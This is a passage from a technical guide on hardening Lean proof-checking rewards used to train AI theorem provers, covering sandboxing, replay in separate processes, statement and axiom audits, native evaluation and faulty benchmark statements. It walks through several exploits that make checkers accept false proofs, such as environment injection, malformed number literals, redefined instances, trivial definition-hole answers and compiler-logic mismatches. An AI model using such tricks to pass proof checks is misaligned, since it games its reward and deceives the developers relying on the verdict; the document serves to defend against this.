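2. **Make the inputs read-only.** Let the build read the challenge file, Lean and the compiled library, but not change them. Keep reference proofs and other rollouts out of its reach.
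3. **Limit what the build inherits.** Run it as an ordinary user and pass only the environment variables it needs, since these often hold passwords. Close other files first, because Landlock doesn't restrict files that were already open.
4. **Remove the network.** Block TCP, UDP and connections to UNIX sockets outside the sandbox.
5. **Limit resources.** Cap running time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. Cap the checker's memory as well, since a low enough limit would have blocked the reference-count bug in Lean's runtime.
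6. **Stop everything.** End all the submission's processes before exporting the proof.
7. **Compute the verdict outside.** Treat a successful build only as permission to check the exported proof. A process that has never run the submission's code should decide the reward.

Lean-eval follows several of these practices. Submitters can change only their own proof files, and the challenge and settings come from a clean copy each time. Only one of the 18 steps in an evaluation should run a submitter's code, and that step runs in the sandbox. Preparing the workspace must not build anything a submitter controls, but a change in April 2026 broke this rule, and the developers reversed the change in May.

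To catch mistakes like this, the developer can test the sandbox with submissions that try to break out. Before each evaluation, lean-eval builds a file that attempts five writes, four of them outside the permitted directory, and confirms that only the permitted one succeeds. Another test puts fake passwords in the surrounding environment and checks that the submission can't read them. In training, a worker that fails either test should stop producing rewards until someone repairs it.

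## Re-checking the exported proof in a separate process

A sandbox protects the machine from a submission, but the submission's code still runs in the same process as the kernel that checks its proof. That code can change the data the verdict depends on without touching any file outside the sandbox.

The most important of these data is the environment, Lean's record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted so far. Lean normally sends each new declaration to the kernel and adds it to the environment once the kernel accepts it. When a later proof uses a theorem, Lean looks it up and doesn't check it again. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a file can add a theorem to the environment without a kernel check. His example defined a command that added a "theorem" of False with a meaningless proof. The next theorem cited it, and Lean accepted that theorem because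 the environment already listed False as proved. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard then had Lean list the axioms the result depended on, and it listed none.

In the discussion of Limperg's example, Mario Carneiro wrote that he had known about the trick for some time and that it comes from Lean 4's design. It doesn't involve a kernel bug. In Lean 3, the environment was a C++ object that users' code could access only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4, it is an ordinary Lean data structure, so any Lean program can construct one with any contents. A file can also redefine the commands people use to inspect a result, including the one that lists axioms.

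One participant suggested that Lean should let users add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. That would block this example, but hostile code could still interfere with the kernel's memory. Carneiro considers it extremely risky to run a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same memory. He thinks C++, Lean and OCaml all offer too little protection against that risk. He prefers to see a proof assistant as a "proof compiler", which turns source code into low-level proofs and leaves the checking to a small separate program.

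By the next day, Scott Morrison had a prototype that loaded a compiled file in a new process and sent its declarations through the kernel again. It rejected the false theorem because the supplied proof had the wrong type. It also rejected a second trick from the discussion, in which a theorem's proof used the theorem itself. The prototype became lean4checker. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described it as the first stage of a plan, to be followed by a reader for exported proofs and then a checker written in Rust.

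### The checks in Lean's documentation

The Lean Language Reference arranges its recommended checks in order of strength. Each protects against everything the previous one does and adds something.

| Check | What it reads | What it replays through a kernel | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor, or a clean build | The source file | Nothing | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics | Honest libraries with no unsound axioms |
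| Axiom list | The environment in the same process | Nothing | Catches gaps and custom axioms, including in earlier theorems | Honest libraries |
| lean4checker | Compiled files | The chosen module, and optionally its imports | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | Well-formed compiled files, an unaltered statement and an uncompromised machine |
| Comparator with an external checker | Exported text | The exported solution | Resists malicious proofs, and bugs in only one of the checkers | A correct challenge file, a secure sandbox, correct code in comparator, a sound logic and no bug that defeats every checker |

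An invalid proof can easily get the check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them next to a nonsensical proof in Lean 4.33.1. The proof used native evaluation and a string function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on extreme inputs. Listing the axioms exposed the problem because native evaluation had added an extra axiom. In Limperg's example, the axiom list looked normal, and only a replay revealed the problem. A reward script therefore needs to check the axioms and replay the proof.

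Since version 4.28.0, Lean has included lean4checker under the name leanchecker, according to *Deprecated*, a notice on Lean's package index, Reservoir. By default, the tool starts from the environment that a module's imports provide and replays only the module's own declarations. With the `--fresh` option, it replays the imports as well, on a single thread, which can be much slower. The default is reasonable for a reward if the developer has already checked the library and submissions can't change it. Both modes use Lean's official kernel, so neither protects against a bug in it.

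lean4checker also doesn't check that the file proves the theorem the developer wanted. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example of a file that redefines addition on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid for the redefined symbol, so it passes a build, an axiom listing and lean4checker. Rute also points out that lean4checker would not have been enough to catch DeepSeek's invalid proofs, because it doesn't confirm that the expected theorem is in the file, and the rest of the file can pass without it.

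Rute proposed an official tool that would replay the proof, track its axioms and compare its statement with a trusted one. Two unofficial tools, one of them SafeVerify, already did something similar. According to its documentation, SafeVerify replays each file's own contents, but not the imports, before comparing the submission with the target file. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it to verify some entries. The Lean FRO later built comparator, originally for the AIMO series of competitions, whose organisers needed a reliable way to judge language models' Lean proofs.

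### Comparator's sequence and assumptions

The developer gives comparator a settings file with the names of the challenge and solution files, the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. The settings also determine whether comparator runs nanoda as a second checker. As the *Comparator* documentation describes, the tool then works in this order:

1. **Build.** It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox.
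2. **Export.** A program called lean4export, in a sandbox of its own, writes the compiled challenge out as text. Comparator then builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. **Compare.** It confirms that each required theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that everything the statement refers to is the same too.
4. **Audit.** It confirms that the solution's proofs use only permitted axioms.
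5. **Replay.** It sends the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda if the developer has enabled it.

Comparator builds and exports the challenge before any of the solution's code runs. This order helps protect the trusted statement, because the solution's code runs too late to influence the exported challenge.

If every step succeeds, comparator guarantees that the listed theorems have the challenge's statements, use no other axioms and have proofs that the kernel accepts. The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

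- The developer controls or trusts the build settings and everything the challenge imports, directly or indirectly.
- Nobody has previously compiled the solution or other hostile files there.
- Landrun and lean4export are installed where comparator can find them.
- Landrun works on that machine, and the solution can't escape from it.
- The Lean kernel is correct or, with nanoda enabled, at least one of the two checkers is.
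- Comparator is not running as a privileged user.

The first assumption matters in training because developers usually download a compiled copy of Mathlib instead of building it. The documentation permits this if they trust that nobody has altered the copy. One altered definition could affect every challenge in the training set.

Comparator runs the official kernel inside its own process. Its developers argue that this is safe, since the worst a submission could do there is make the kernel accept a bad proof, and the same exploit should also work on a kernel in a separate process. This argument is reasonable for a single kernel but weaker when a developer relies on two, because a submission that used a memory bug to take over comparator might also be able to falsify the second checker's reported verdict. Such an attack is plausible, since the reference-count bug of August 2026 corrupted memory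 in the official kernel. Böving has said he would like to move the replay into a separate process, but Lean's memory management makes this difficult. For now, a developer can use another script to run the second checker on the export, and require both checkers to accept the proof.

Comparator can also reject valid proofs. In December 2025, Jason Gross reported in the forum thread *Comparator* that the tool failed with a kernel error when a proof used Lean's standard axiom about quotients. Böving suspected that the replay code, taken from lean4checker, failed only on very small files, in which nothing had loaded the definition of equality before the axiom needed it. Developers would catch this kind of fault by including a few tiny valid proofs in their test set.

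### Compiled files and exported text

Lean's compiled `.olean` files are designed to load quickly. Lean maps each file into memory, where the program can use its bytes directly as objects with pointers between them. Lean assumes that the file is well formed and follows the pointers without checking them. This is convenient for a library with thousands of files, but here the process that wrote the file also ran the submission's code, so the file may not be well formed.

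An export is a text file containing the same declarations. *Export format*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, says that lean4export now writes NDJSON, a format with one JSON record per line. A program that reads the export builds its own objects from these records, so the file can't place a ready-made object in the checker's memory. The chapter calls producing an export "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem", since anyone can write a program to check the result.

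*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) shows how much the format matters. Hanson's file ran code during the build to create a number literal whose data in memory did not represent any natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic assumes valid numbers, and it returned contradictory results for two comparisons involving this one. The file used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom list contained nothing unusual.

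Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof because they loaded the compiled file, which preserved the malformed object, and the kernel repeated the error. Comparator rejected the proof because lean4export wrote the literal out as an ordinary string of digits. Reading those digits back produced an ordinary number, which caused one of the comparisons to fail.

SafeVerify's developer, GasStationManager, fixed the tool less than six hours later. SafeVerify was always meant to reject definitions marked unsafe, and the exploit needed one. But the tool checked for them only after the replay, which had silently skipped them. It now checks before the replay. This change blocks Hanson's file but not every malformed object.

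People in the thread disagreed about where the fault lay. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with built-in arithmetic should either make it robust or leave such calculations to the compiler. Böving called the number a red herring, because a specially made `.olean` file could also contain pointers to the wrong parts of memory, and the kernel can't check every pointer it follows. The kernel also uses the hash codes stored with expressions when testing whether two expressions are equal, without checking that the codes are correct. He concluded that the only consistent defence is not to load `.olean` files from an attacker.

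Nobody in the thread demonstrated the pointer attack, but Böving's conclusion is still right for a reward. Adding checks to the kernel one by one would slow Lean down for everyone and probably miss some cases. Exporting the proof as text and reading it back removes all malformed objects, provided the program reading the text is memory-safe.

Comparator still has to load the solution's compiled file, which it does with lean4export. A malformed file might take control of lean4export, so it runs in a sandbox. Even then, it could only write different text, which would still have to pass the comparison, the audit and the replay. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust that the exported text matches the solution.

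The challenge's export must be correct because comparator takes the trusted statement from it. If a bug in lean4export misrepresented a definition in the same way in both the challenge and solution exports, comparator would not detect it. *Export format* suggests having the external checker print the declarations in readable form so that a person can check them. Nobody reads this printout when the reward is computed automatically, so the developer should review it for at least a sample of challenges before training starts.

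The exported text can also contain false information. When a file declares an inductive type, the export includes the computation rules for its recursor. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a page in the Lean Kernel Arena, describes a 128-line export in which a wrong rule for the natural numbers leads to a proof of False. A correct checker derives the rules again and compares them with the supplied ones. The page warns about checkers that accidentally compare the supplied rules with themselves, since they would accept any rule.

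Exports are also large. Lean's `Init` module, which contains basic types and tactics, exports to 331.7 megabytes and 6.5 million lines of text, according to Lean's *Test "init"*. One fast checker checked it in 3.87 seconds using about 940 megabytes of memory. Mathlib is far larger. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, said that replaying a full environment is not suitable for an AI training loop.

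Bailey's objection is convincing if the checker replays the whole library for every rollout. But the library stays the same between rollouts, so a developer could check it once and then replay only what each submission adds. The checker would have to use its own trusted copy of the library and reject any submission that supplied a different version of a library declaration.

### Which kernel bugs survived the export

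The August 2026 fixes give a rough idea of how much a separate replay adds when the official kernel is the only checker. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. They describe five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. For each of the six, they state whether comparator's users were affected.

| What went unchecked | Described as | Affected comparator users? |
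|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in the value of an opaque definition | Soundness bug | No |
| Stray variables in other places | Possible soundness issue | No |
| A fault in the module system | Soundness issue | No |
| Names that clashed with the kernel's own names for nested types | Soundness bug | No |
| Arguments to certain unused parameters of nested types | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Universe levels that could simplify to that of `Prop` | Soundness bug | Yes |

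Of the other six changes, four add protective checks and two concern bugs with no known effect on soundness.

Comparator's users were therefore safe from four of the six problems, even with the official kernel alone. According to Lean's notes, some of the bugs could be exploited only by a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, while others could still be exploited after the proof was exported. The stray variables probably belong to the first group, because finished declarations don't need them and the export format cannot represent them.

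Re-checking with the official kernel in a clean process did not catch the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura explains in his postmortem that the bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, by code that sent a declaration directly to the kernel, because Lean's front end catches the mistake in ordinary source text. But the attacker needed that code only to create the bad declaration. Once the declaration existed, lean4export could write it out as valid text, and the kernel accepted it again.

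The six problems are only the ones people happened to find and fix in one release, and a single remaining bug is enough to prove any statement, so four out of six should not be read as a success rate. Judging by Lean's notes for the next release, version 4.33.1, an export would probably not have stopped any of Selsam's three bugs, which would make the tally four out of nine.

A better argument for re-checking is the difference in how hard the exploits were to find. Limperg's trick took a few lines of ordinary Lean, and a policy could plausibly stumble on something like it. The bugs that survived an export were flaws in how the kernel handled unusual declarations and terms, and experts found several of them only by searching with the help of strong AI models.

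### Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath

Other proof assistants differ mainly in how much they leave to a separate process. Rocq comes with rocqchk, which loads compiled libraries and type-checks them again outside the main system. Like lean4checker, it reads binary files. Böving suspected that malformed objects could fool Rocq's kernel too, because it also relies on objects being built in the normal way, but nobody in Hanson's thread tested this.

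Isabelle relies more on protection inside the process. Its kernel follows the LCF architecture, so a direct counterpart of Limperg's trick should fail as long as the programming language protects the kernel. Carneiro thinks some dialects of ML, the language family used for Isabelle's kernel, may be strict enough, but the ones people use usually aren't. Isabelle can also record proofs for a separate checker, but developers have to turn this on, and it makes files larger and builds slower.

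Metamath avoids most of the problem. A Metamath database is a text file that contains every step of every proof and no executable code, so a submission needs no build and is already in the form a separate checker would read. Many people have written verifiers for it because the basic operation is just substituting expressions for variables and comparing the results. The disadvantage for training is that the model has to write all the steps itself or use a separate program to produce them, whereas a single Lean tactic can fill in hundreds. Carneiro's later system, Metamath Zero, separates a trusted specification from the untrusted proof, and Rute cited it as a precedent for the tool he wanted for Lean.

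## Checking the statement, the axioms and the dependencies

A replay confirms that each proof in a submission establishes the statement attached to it, but not that the developer set that statement or that the proof uses only assumptions the developer allows. A correct kernel accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It also accepts a proof of the right theorem that cites an axiom declared in the submission, because Lean lets any file declare axioms.

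### Comparing what the statement means

Rute's file proves 1 + 0 = 0 by changing the meaning of `+`, while the theorem's text remains ordinary Lean. To interpret `+`, Lean's elaborator looks for an instance, a registered definition of addition for the type in question. Lean's library registers one for the natural numbers, and Rute's file registers another that defines it as multiplication. When both apply, Lean normally picks the newer one.

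| | Challenge | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the theorem | `1 + 0 = 0` | `1 + 0 = 0` |
| What `+` refers to | The library's instance, addition | The file's own instance, multiplication |
| After computing the left side | 1 = 0 | 0 = 0 |
| Status | False | True by computation |

Displaying the finished theorem in Lean doesn't reveal the difference, because Lean still prints `1 + 0 = 0` and leaves out the instance. Only the low-level term names the instance.

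Comparing the theorem's own term is still not enough. Suppose a challenge file defines `Good n` to mean that some pair of primes above n differ by two, and asks for a proof that every n is good. This is the twin prime conjecture. A submission could define `Good n` as `True` and prove the theorem in one step. In both files, the theorem's term is `∀ n, Good n`. The checker therefore has to compare the definitions too, and whatever those definitions use:

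1. Look up the required theorem in both exports, and reject the submission if it is missing.
2. Compare the two statements term by term, including their universe levels.
3. List every constant (a named definition, type or theorem) that the statement mentions.
4. Compare the two versions of each constant: its kind, its type and, for a definition, its value.
5. Add the constants that these declarations mention, and continue until nothing new appears.

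*Comparator* describes a check of this kind. The check always includes the core declarations that have a special meaning to the kernel, even if the statement doesn't mention them, so both files must import Lean's standard prelude. The submission can still add lemmas and definitions that the statement doesn't use.

Some tools check proofs without a challenge file. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* describes a checker that audits axioms, replays the proof and rejects source text containing phrases such as "local instance" or "local notation". This checker would probably reject Rute's example. But like Meituan's syntax-tree check, a list of forbidden phrases catches only known tricks. The documentation warns that the tool can't guarantee soundness and recommends a challenge file for critical proofs.

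A developer also has to decide how strictly to compare the two statements. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of an online proof-checking tool, describes two modes. One compares statements at face value, which is fast but may very rarely reject a valid proof. The other, the default, lets the kernel simplify both statements first. Rute worried about mismatches in honest submissions, where the elaborator picks different instances for the two files although both compute to the same thing. In training, the face-value comparison is usually better. The model receives the exact text of the theorem, so honest submissions can copy it, and a submission can't slow down the comparison by making the kernel simplify an enormous term.

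Mario Carneiro suggested a different design in the discussion of Rute's proposal. The trusted file defines the statement as a named proposition, the submission imports that file, and the kernel checks that the submitted proof has that proposition as its type. This avoids comparing two separate environments, which Carneiro expected to be difficult in Lean. Rute replied that people don't usually train models on theorems in this form, and that the design becomes awkward when the submission also has to supply a definition. Carneiro agreed that it handles universe levels badly. Comparator's approach fits existing datasets better, but more code has to be correct.

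### Imports and library versions

Carneiro noticed that SafeVerify trusted a submission's imports, so an author could hide malformed declarations in a second file and import it. GasStationManager, who wrote the tool, had assumed that each submission would be a single file in a fixed Lean installation. A training pipeline can enforce this by accepting one file and allowing imports only from a short list of trusted modules. By default, Axiom Math's tool replaces the submission's imports with a standard header, which is also faster because the server can reuse a library it has already loaded.

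The challenge and the submission must use the same versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a library update can change a definition so that the same challenge text states a different theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that every dataset list the versions it was written for. After an upgrade, a developer can re-export all the challenges and review those whose statements or definitions have changed.

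### When the solver supplies a definition

Some tasks ask for an answer as well as a proof. The challenge then leaves a definition open, which comparator's documentation calls a definition hole. In the documentation's simplest example, the solver must choose a natural number called `large` and prove that 37 < `large`, so 38 is a valid choice.

For each hole, comparator confirms that the submitted definition has the right name, type, universe levels and safety level, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that it type-checks. It doesn't judge whether the definition is a sensible answer. The documentation illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge leaves open a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and asks for a proof of:

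`RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution`

The challenge's author wants the solver to fill the hole with `True` or `False`, but the solver can fill it with `RiemannHypothesis` instead. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds", which has a one-step proof. The statement, the axioms and the kernel check are still in order. *Comparator* therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every task with a hole.

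The same trick works on numerical questions. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property can define the answer as "the smallest number with this property". The challenge's author wanted a closed form, such as 42 or 2ⁿ − 1, but Axiom Math points out in its documentation that nobody has a precise definition of a closed form, so its tool doesn't check for one.

In training, the developer can often redesign the task so that the extra judge is simple:

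- **Yes-or-no questions.** Remove the hole, write one challenge for the claim and another for its negation, and accept a proof of either.
- **Numbers with a known answer.** Require the answer to be a plain numeral, and have a separate script compare it with the reference.
- **Programs.** Run the submitted function on test inputs with a time limit, as well as checking its proof.
- **Everything else.** Use a human or a language model as the judge, or leave the task out. A language model can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

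If a task contains a hole to be filled by an answer with some property, a disproof has to show that no answer has that property. Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026) records that its tool adopted this rule on 29 July 2026. Before then, a disproof only had to show that the answer defined in the file lacked the property. A solver could apparently have chosen a wrong answer, proved that it was wrong and passed the disproof check.

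Also in the thread on Rute's proposal, Niels Voss gave an example of why programs need tests. Suppose a student has to write a function that returns a prime larger than its input. The student can prove that such a function exists, then use a Lean feature for possibly endless recursion to produce one that has the required type but loops forever. GasStationManager had banned this feature from submissions for that reason. Rute added that a student could also use a library function that searches for the smallest suitable number. It eventually returns a prime but may be far too slow, and the proof doesn't show this.

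### The axiom audit

An axiom is a declaration that has a statement but no proof. To find the axioms behind a theorem, an audit has to follow everything the theorem uses, because a proof with no visible gap may cite a lemma that has one:

1. Put the target theorem on a list of constants to visit.
2. Take a constant from the list. If it is an axiom, record its name and statement.
3. Collect every constant that appears in its type and in its body, which is the proof of a theorem or the value of a definition.
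4. Put the constants not yet visited on the list, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.
5. Compare the recorded axioms with an allowlist. Reject the submission if any axiom is missing from the list or has a different statement there.

Suppose `main` cites `helper`, and `helper` has `sorry` in place of a proof. The audit visits `main` and then `helper`, where it finds the gap axiom `sorryAx`. That axiom isn't on the allowlist, so the audit rejects `main`. Because the audit visits each constant only once, it takes much less computation than checking the proofs.

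The Lean Language Reference describes three axioms as standard and benign, and a typical allowlist contains only these:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotient types, which treat related elements as the same. It makes related elements equal in the quotient.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that is known to be non-empty. Lean's library uses it to show that every proposition is either true or false.

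A custom axiom can be harmful even if it is true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an axiom that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. This is true for real numbers, as multiplying both sides by 1 + a shows, so it can't lead to a contradiction. But a model that is allowed to declare such axioms can assume the hard step of every problem.

Some tasks need an extra axiom. According to Rute, some problems in the benchmark CombiBench use them. Axiom Math's tool has an option that permits the axioms in the trusted statement, provided the submission declares them with the same names, universe parameters and types. Checking only the names would be unsafe, because a submission could reuse a permitted name for a stronger axiom.

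An audit is reliable only if the environment it reads is reliable. After Lean 4.19 began processing parts of a file in parallel, a bug could make the axiom listing skip constants that were missing from the kernel's own records. Lean's developers later fixed it. Carneiro considered the listing correct for any environment that the kernel itself would build, which is a good reason to run the audit after the replay or on the exported text. Axiom Math's tool trusts Lean's environment for speed, and its documentation advises users with untrusted code to add a tool that runs proofs in isolation. Axiom Math's tool also lets users list lemmas that may contain gaps, and since July 2026 it has not checked those lemmas for disallowed axioms. That list should be empty in a reward script.

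These checks can also reject valid work. Axiom Math reports that it corrected three such errors in its own tool in June and July 2026. The tool had rejected some harmless kinds of definition, treated a submission's dependencies as forbidden axioms, and rejected correct solutions because it expanded the challenge's empty definition before comparing statements. A developer can look for similar errors by running the full check on known valid proofs that use many features of Lean.

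### What native evaluation adds to the trusted base

Some proofs are mostly computation. For example, Lean can prove that a large number is prime by evaluating a function that tests for primality. The kernel can evaluate the function by expanding definitions step by step, but this may be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the function, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result as part of the proof.

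Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted computing base, along with every faster replacement that someone has supplied for a function. Many functions in Lean's library have a definition that the kernel uses and a different implementation for compiled programs. If the two disagree, native evaluation can be used to prove a statement that can be refuted in Lean's logic. Submissions can also attach such replacements to their own functions. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, concluded that users of native evaluation were trusting an "unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He thought that recording the use of native evaluation helped only people who wanted to confirm that it hadn't been used.

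The Lean Language Reference is more lenient towards specific tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length strings of bits. It calls honest uses of them generally trustworthy because they rely on a larger but still fixed and vetted body of code. People have also accepted proofs with native evaluation after reading them, though nobody can review every rollout this way. In a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Voss recalled that the company Harmonic had used `native_decide` in its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and found them acceptable, though a bit scary because they made Lean report internal errors.

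### One axiom for each computation

Until Lean 4.28, all native evaluation used the same mechanism. The proof contained the computation, the kernel called compiled code to evaluate it, and the axiom listing showed `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a new design, which took effect in version 4.29.0. According to the documentation in Lean's source code, the tactic now compiles and runs the test, confirms that the result is true, and adds an axiom stating that result. Each computation gets its own axiom with an automatically generated name.

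| | Lean 4.28 and earlier | Lean 4.29 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the compiled code | The kernel, while checking the proof | The tactic, before the kernel checks the proof |
| Axioms in the listing | `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` | One per computation, with `._native.` in its name |
| Denylist of the two old names | Rejects the proof | Accepts the proof |
| Allowlist of the three standard axioms | Rejects the proof | Rejects the proof |

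A reward script that searched for the old names would therefore have silently stopped working when the developer upgraded Lean. This mistake is easy to make. In June 2026, the Lean Language Reference's section on axiom listings still named only `Lean.trustCompiler` as the sign of native evaluation, although the end of the same chapter described the change. An allowlist works with both versions because it rejects any name not on it.

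The change also makes the audit more important. Under the old design, external checkers couldn't check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so a replay happened to give some protection. The new design records the result of the computation as an ordinary axiom. A checker confirms that an axiom's statement is well formed but has no proof to check, so a replay without an allowlist of axioms can succeed.

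Axiom Math's tool can permit native evaluation by allowing every axiom whose name fits the new pattern, but its documentation warns against this for untrusted code, because an adversary can give a malicious axiom a matching name. Copying another project's allowlist is also risky. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, noticed that Mathlib's daily check with nanoda permitted `Lean.trustCompiler` alongside the standard three axioms. Under the old design, the check would still have caught `native_decide`, which also needed `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom not on the list, but a slightly different list could have let it through.

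### The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof that shows how a mismatch between compiled code and the logic produces a false proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine formal proof of it that was 13 million lines long.

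The short "proof" needs no kernel bug, only native evaluation and a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. It asks this function for a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position:

1. By the function's logical definition, nothing exists at that position, so the result is the empty string. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
2. The compiled version of the function returns the whole original string. Native evaluation records this result as an axiom.
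3. Together, the two results make the empty string equal to a non-empty one. This is a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

The axiom listing shows the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The proof fails an allowlist of the standard three but passes a denylist of the old names.

Trail of Bits found the disagreement while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report, but making the two versions of the function agree took five days. A reward that bans native evaluation doesn't depend on how quickly people find and fix such disagreements.

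The ban rejects some valid proofs that need heavy computation. A converter can recover some of these by replacing `native_decide` with a version of the tactic that makes the kernel do the computation. Axiom Math's repair tool tries this replacement and warns the user when it fails.

### Rocq, Isabelle, Dafny and Verus

Other systems need the same checks, but their audit commands don't all cover the same assumptions. Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, both rely on an automated solver and lack a small proof kernel.

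| System | How a submission can assume something | How to find it | What the usual listing can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Axioms, and lemmas closed with `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | Results computed by the kernel's fast evaluators, including one that uses compiled code |
| Isabelle | Axioms, `sorry`, and oracles (outside procedures whose results the kernel accepts) | `thm_oracles` for oracles and `sorry` | Axioms that a theory adds directly |
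| Dafny | `assume` statements, and lemmas without a proof | `dafny audit` | Mistakes in the solver or in the translation to it |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, and functions whose bodies it doesn't check | A source check, or the option that forbids such shortcuts | Mistakes in the solver or in the translation to it |

In Rocq, an allowlist of axioms is not enough to exclude compiled code, so the developer also has to turn off native compilation. In Isabelle, the `eval` method runs generated code and leaves an oracle in the listing, so an allowlist of oracles can exclude it. The developer also has to compare the submission's axioms with those of a trusted theory.

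For Dafny and Verus, the statement to compare is the contract and every function and predicate it mentions. Tan's rule against altering the Dafny contract follows the same principle. If a submission is allowed to edit a predicate that the contract uses, it can weaken the task without changing the contract.

### Faulty statements in the training set

All these comparisons assume the challenge file is right. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev said that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest difficulty is misformalization, meaning a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem.

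Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how common such faults are in five Lean benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions with 10,318 problems in total and obtained 4,833 findings. Several versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, so the counts include many problems more than once. The main kinds were:

| Finding | Count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | Lean defines a/0 as 0 |
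| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | 2 − 3 is 0 |
| Function outside its usual domain | 540 | The square root of −1 is 0 |
| Integer division | 538 | 1/4 is 0 |
| Axiom in the problem file | 199 | A solver can cite the axiom |
| Counterexample | 79 | The theorem is false |

Most findings are warnings, not confirmed defects. When the researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand, they judged 42 to be real problems. Only 398 of the 4,833 findings are mechanically certified (one passage in the paper gives 399). Of these, 199 are axioms, all from a single release of ProverBench. An axiom in a file doesn't show that the theorem is false or empty, so the other 199 are a better count of statements that a program has shown to be defective.

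In one example, the problem is to find the day t, between 1 and 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, in which 4 − 24 is 0, so the expression equals 180 on every day in the range. The formal theorem is therefore false and has no valid proof.

A false theorem does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it lowers every model's score. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unsolvable problems, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. A false theorem has no valid proof, so in training the policy can earn reward from it only when the checker accepts an invalid proof.

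Contradictory hypotheses cause the opposite problem by making the theorem trivially provable. An early version of CombiBench included an olympiad problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the formal statement required that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and a model can derive the conclusion without reasoning about words. The fix is to exclude only periods greater than 0 and smaller than N.

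To screen for contradictory hypotheses, a developer can keep a theorem's hypotheses, replace its conclusion with `False`, and run automatic tactics or an existing prover on the result. If the kernel accepts a proof, no case satisfies the hypotheses, and the developer should remove the task from the training set. Some valid problems also fail this test. A task to show that no object has certain properties may already have `False` as its conclusion, and deriving a contradiction is then the intended solution.

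A failed search for a contradiction doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, since the prover may just be too weak. An example that satisfies all of them, such as a specific word and a specific N, is stronger evidence when it comes with a proof that the kernel can check. The developer can ask a model for such examples, because a wrong one will fail the check. The audit's counterexample checker looks for false theorems by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It uses native evaluation for some of these tests, so in a strict pipeline the kernel should confirm each counterexample before the developer discards the problem.

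Some faults arise when a language model translates problems into Lean. By default, Lean can treat a mistyped variable name as a new variable and add it to the theorem without reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off in benchmark files so that such a typo stops the file from compiling.

None of these tests can show whether a consistent, provable statement is the intended one. The researchers asked language models to check 92 formal statements against the original problems for six kinds of error. The two main models found 87% and 91% of the known errors, but only 30% and 24% of their warnings were correct. The models can narrow down what people have to read, but with so many false alarms they shouldn't decide alone which problems to remove.

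## Cross-checking with several independent checkers

A bug in the program that replays proofs can let a submission earn a reward it doesn't deserve, even if the submission has the right statement and uses only permitted axioms. Since an export is plain text, a developer can run several checkers on the same file and give the reward only if all of them accept it. An extra checker helps only if it rejects an invalid proof that the others accept, so it is more useful the less its mistakes overlap with theirs.

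### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 submission in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept the same bad submission with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. If each checker has error rate *p* and the errors have correlation ρ, the probability is:

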